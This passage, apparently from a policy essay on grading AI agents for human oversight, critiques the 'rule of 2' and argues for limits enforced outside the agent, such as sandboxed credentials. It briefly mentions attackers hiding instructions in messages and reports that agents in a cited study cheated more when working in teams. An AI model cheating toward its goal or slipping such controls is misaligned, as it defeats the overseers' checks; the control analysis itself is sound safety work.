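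Counting risky features doesn't work well either. Nannini and colleagues describe the "rule of 2", which Spain's data protection authority adopted in February 2026. Under this rule, an agent should have human oversight if it handles untrusted input, accesses sensitive data and takes autonomous actions that affect people. This is a sensible precaution against attackers who hide instructions in a message or web page. But the refund agent and the coding agent both have all three features, so the rule doesn't distinguish an agent that can lose $5,000 a day from one that can delete every booking. Singapore's impact factors separate them by only one point.

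Grading works better when it is based on limits enforced from outside the agent. The refund agent can return money only to cards that guests have already used, and only up to a known amount. The coding agent has no comparable limit. If the chain replaced the coding agent's live credentials with access to a test copy and had an engineer install each change, the agent could still run code and would still get a "yes", but it would deserve a much lower grade. Someone could check that grade by trying to reach the live servers from the agent's machine.

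This works for access and resources, but not for unintended ways of pursuing a goal. Vaid's agents rarely cheated when working alone, so a low grade based on that behaviour would have been accurate only until they joined a team.
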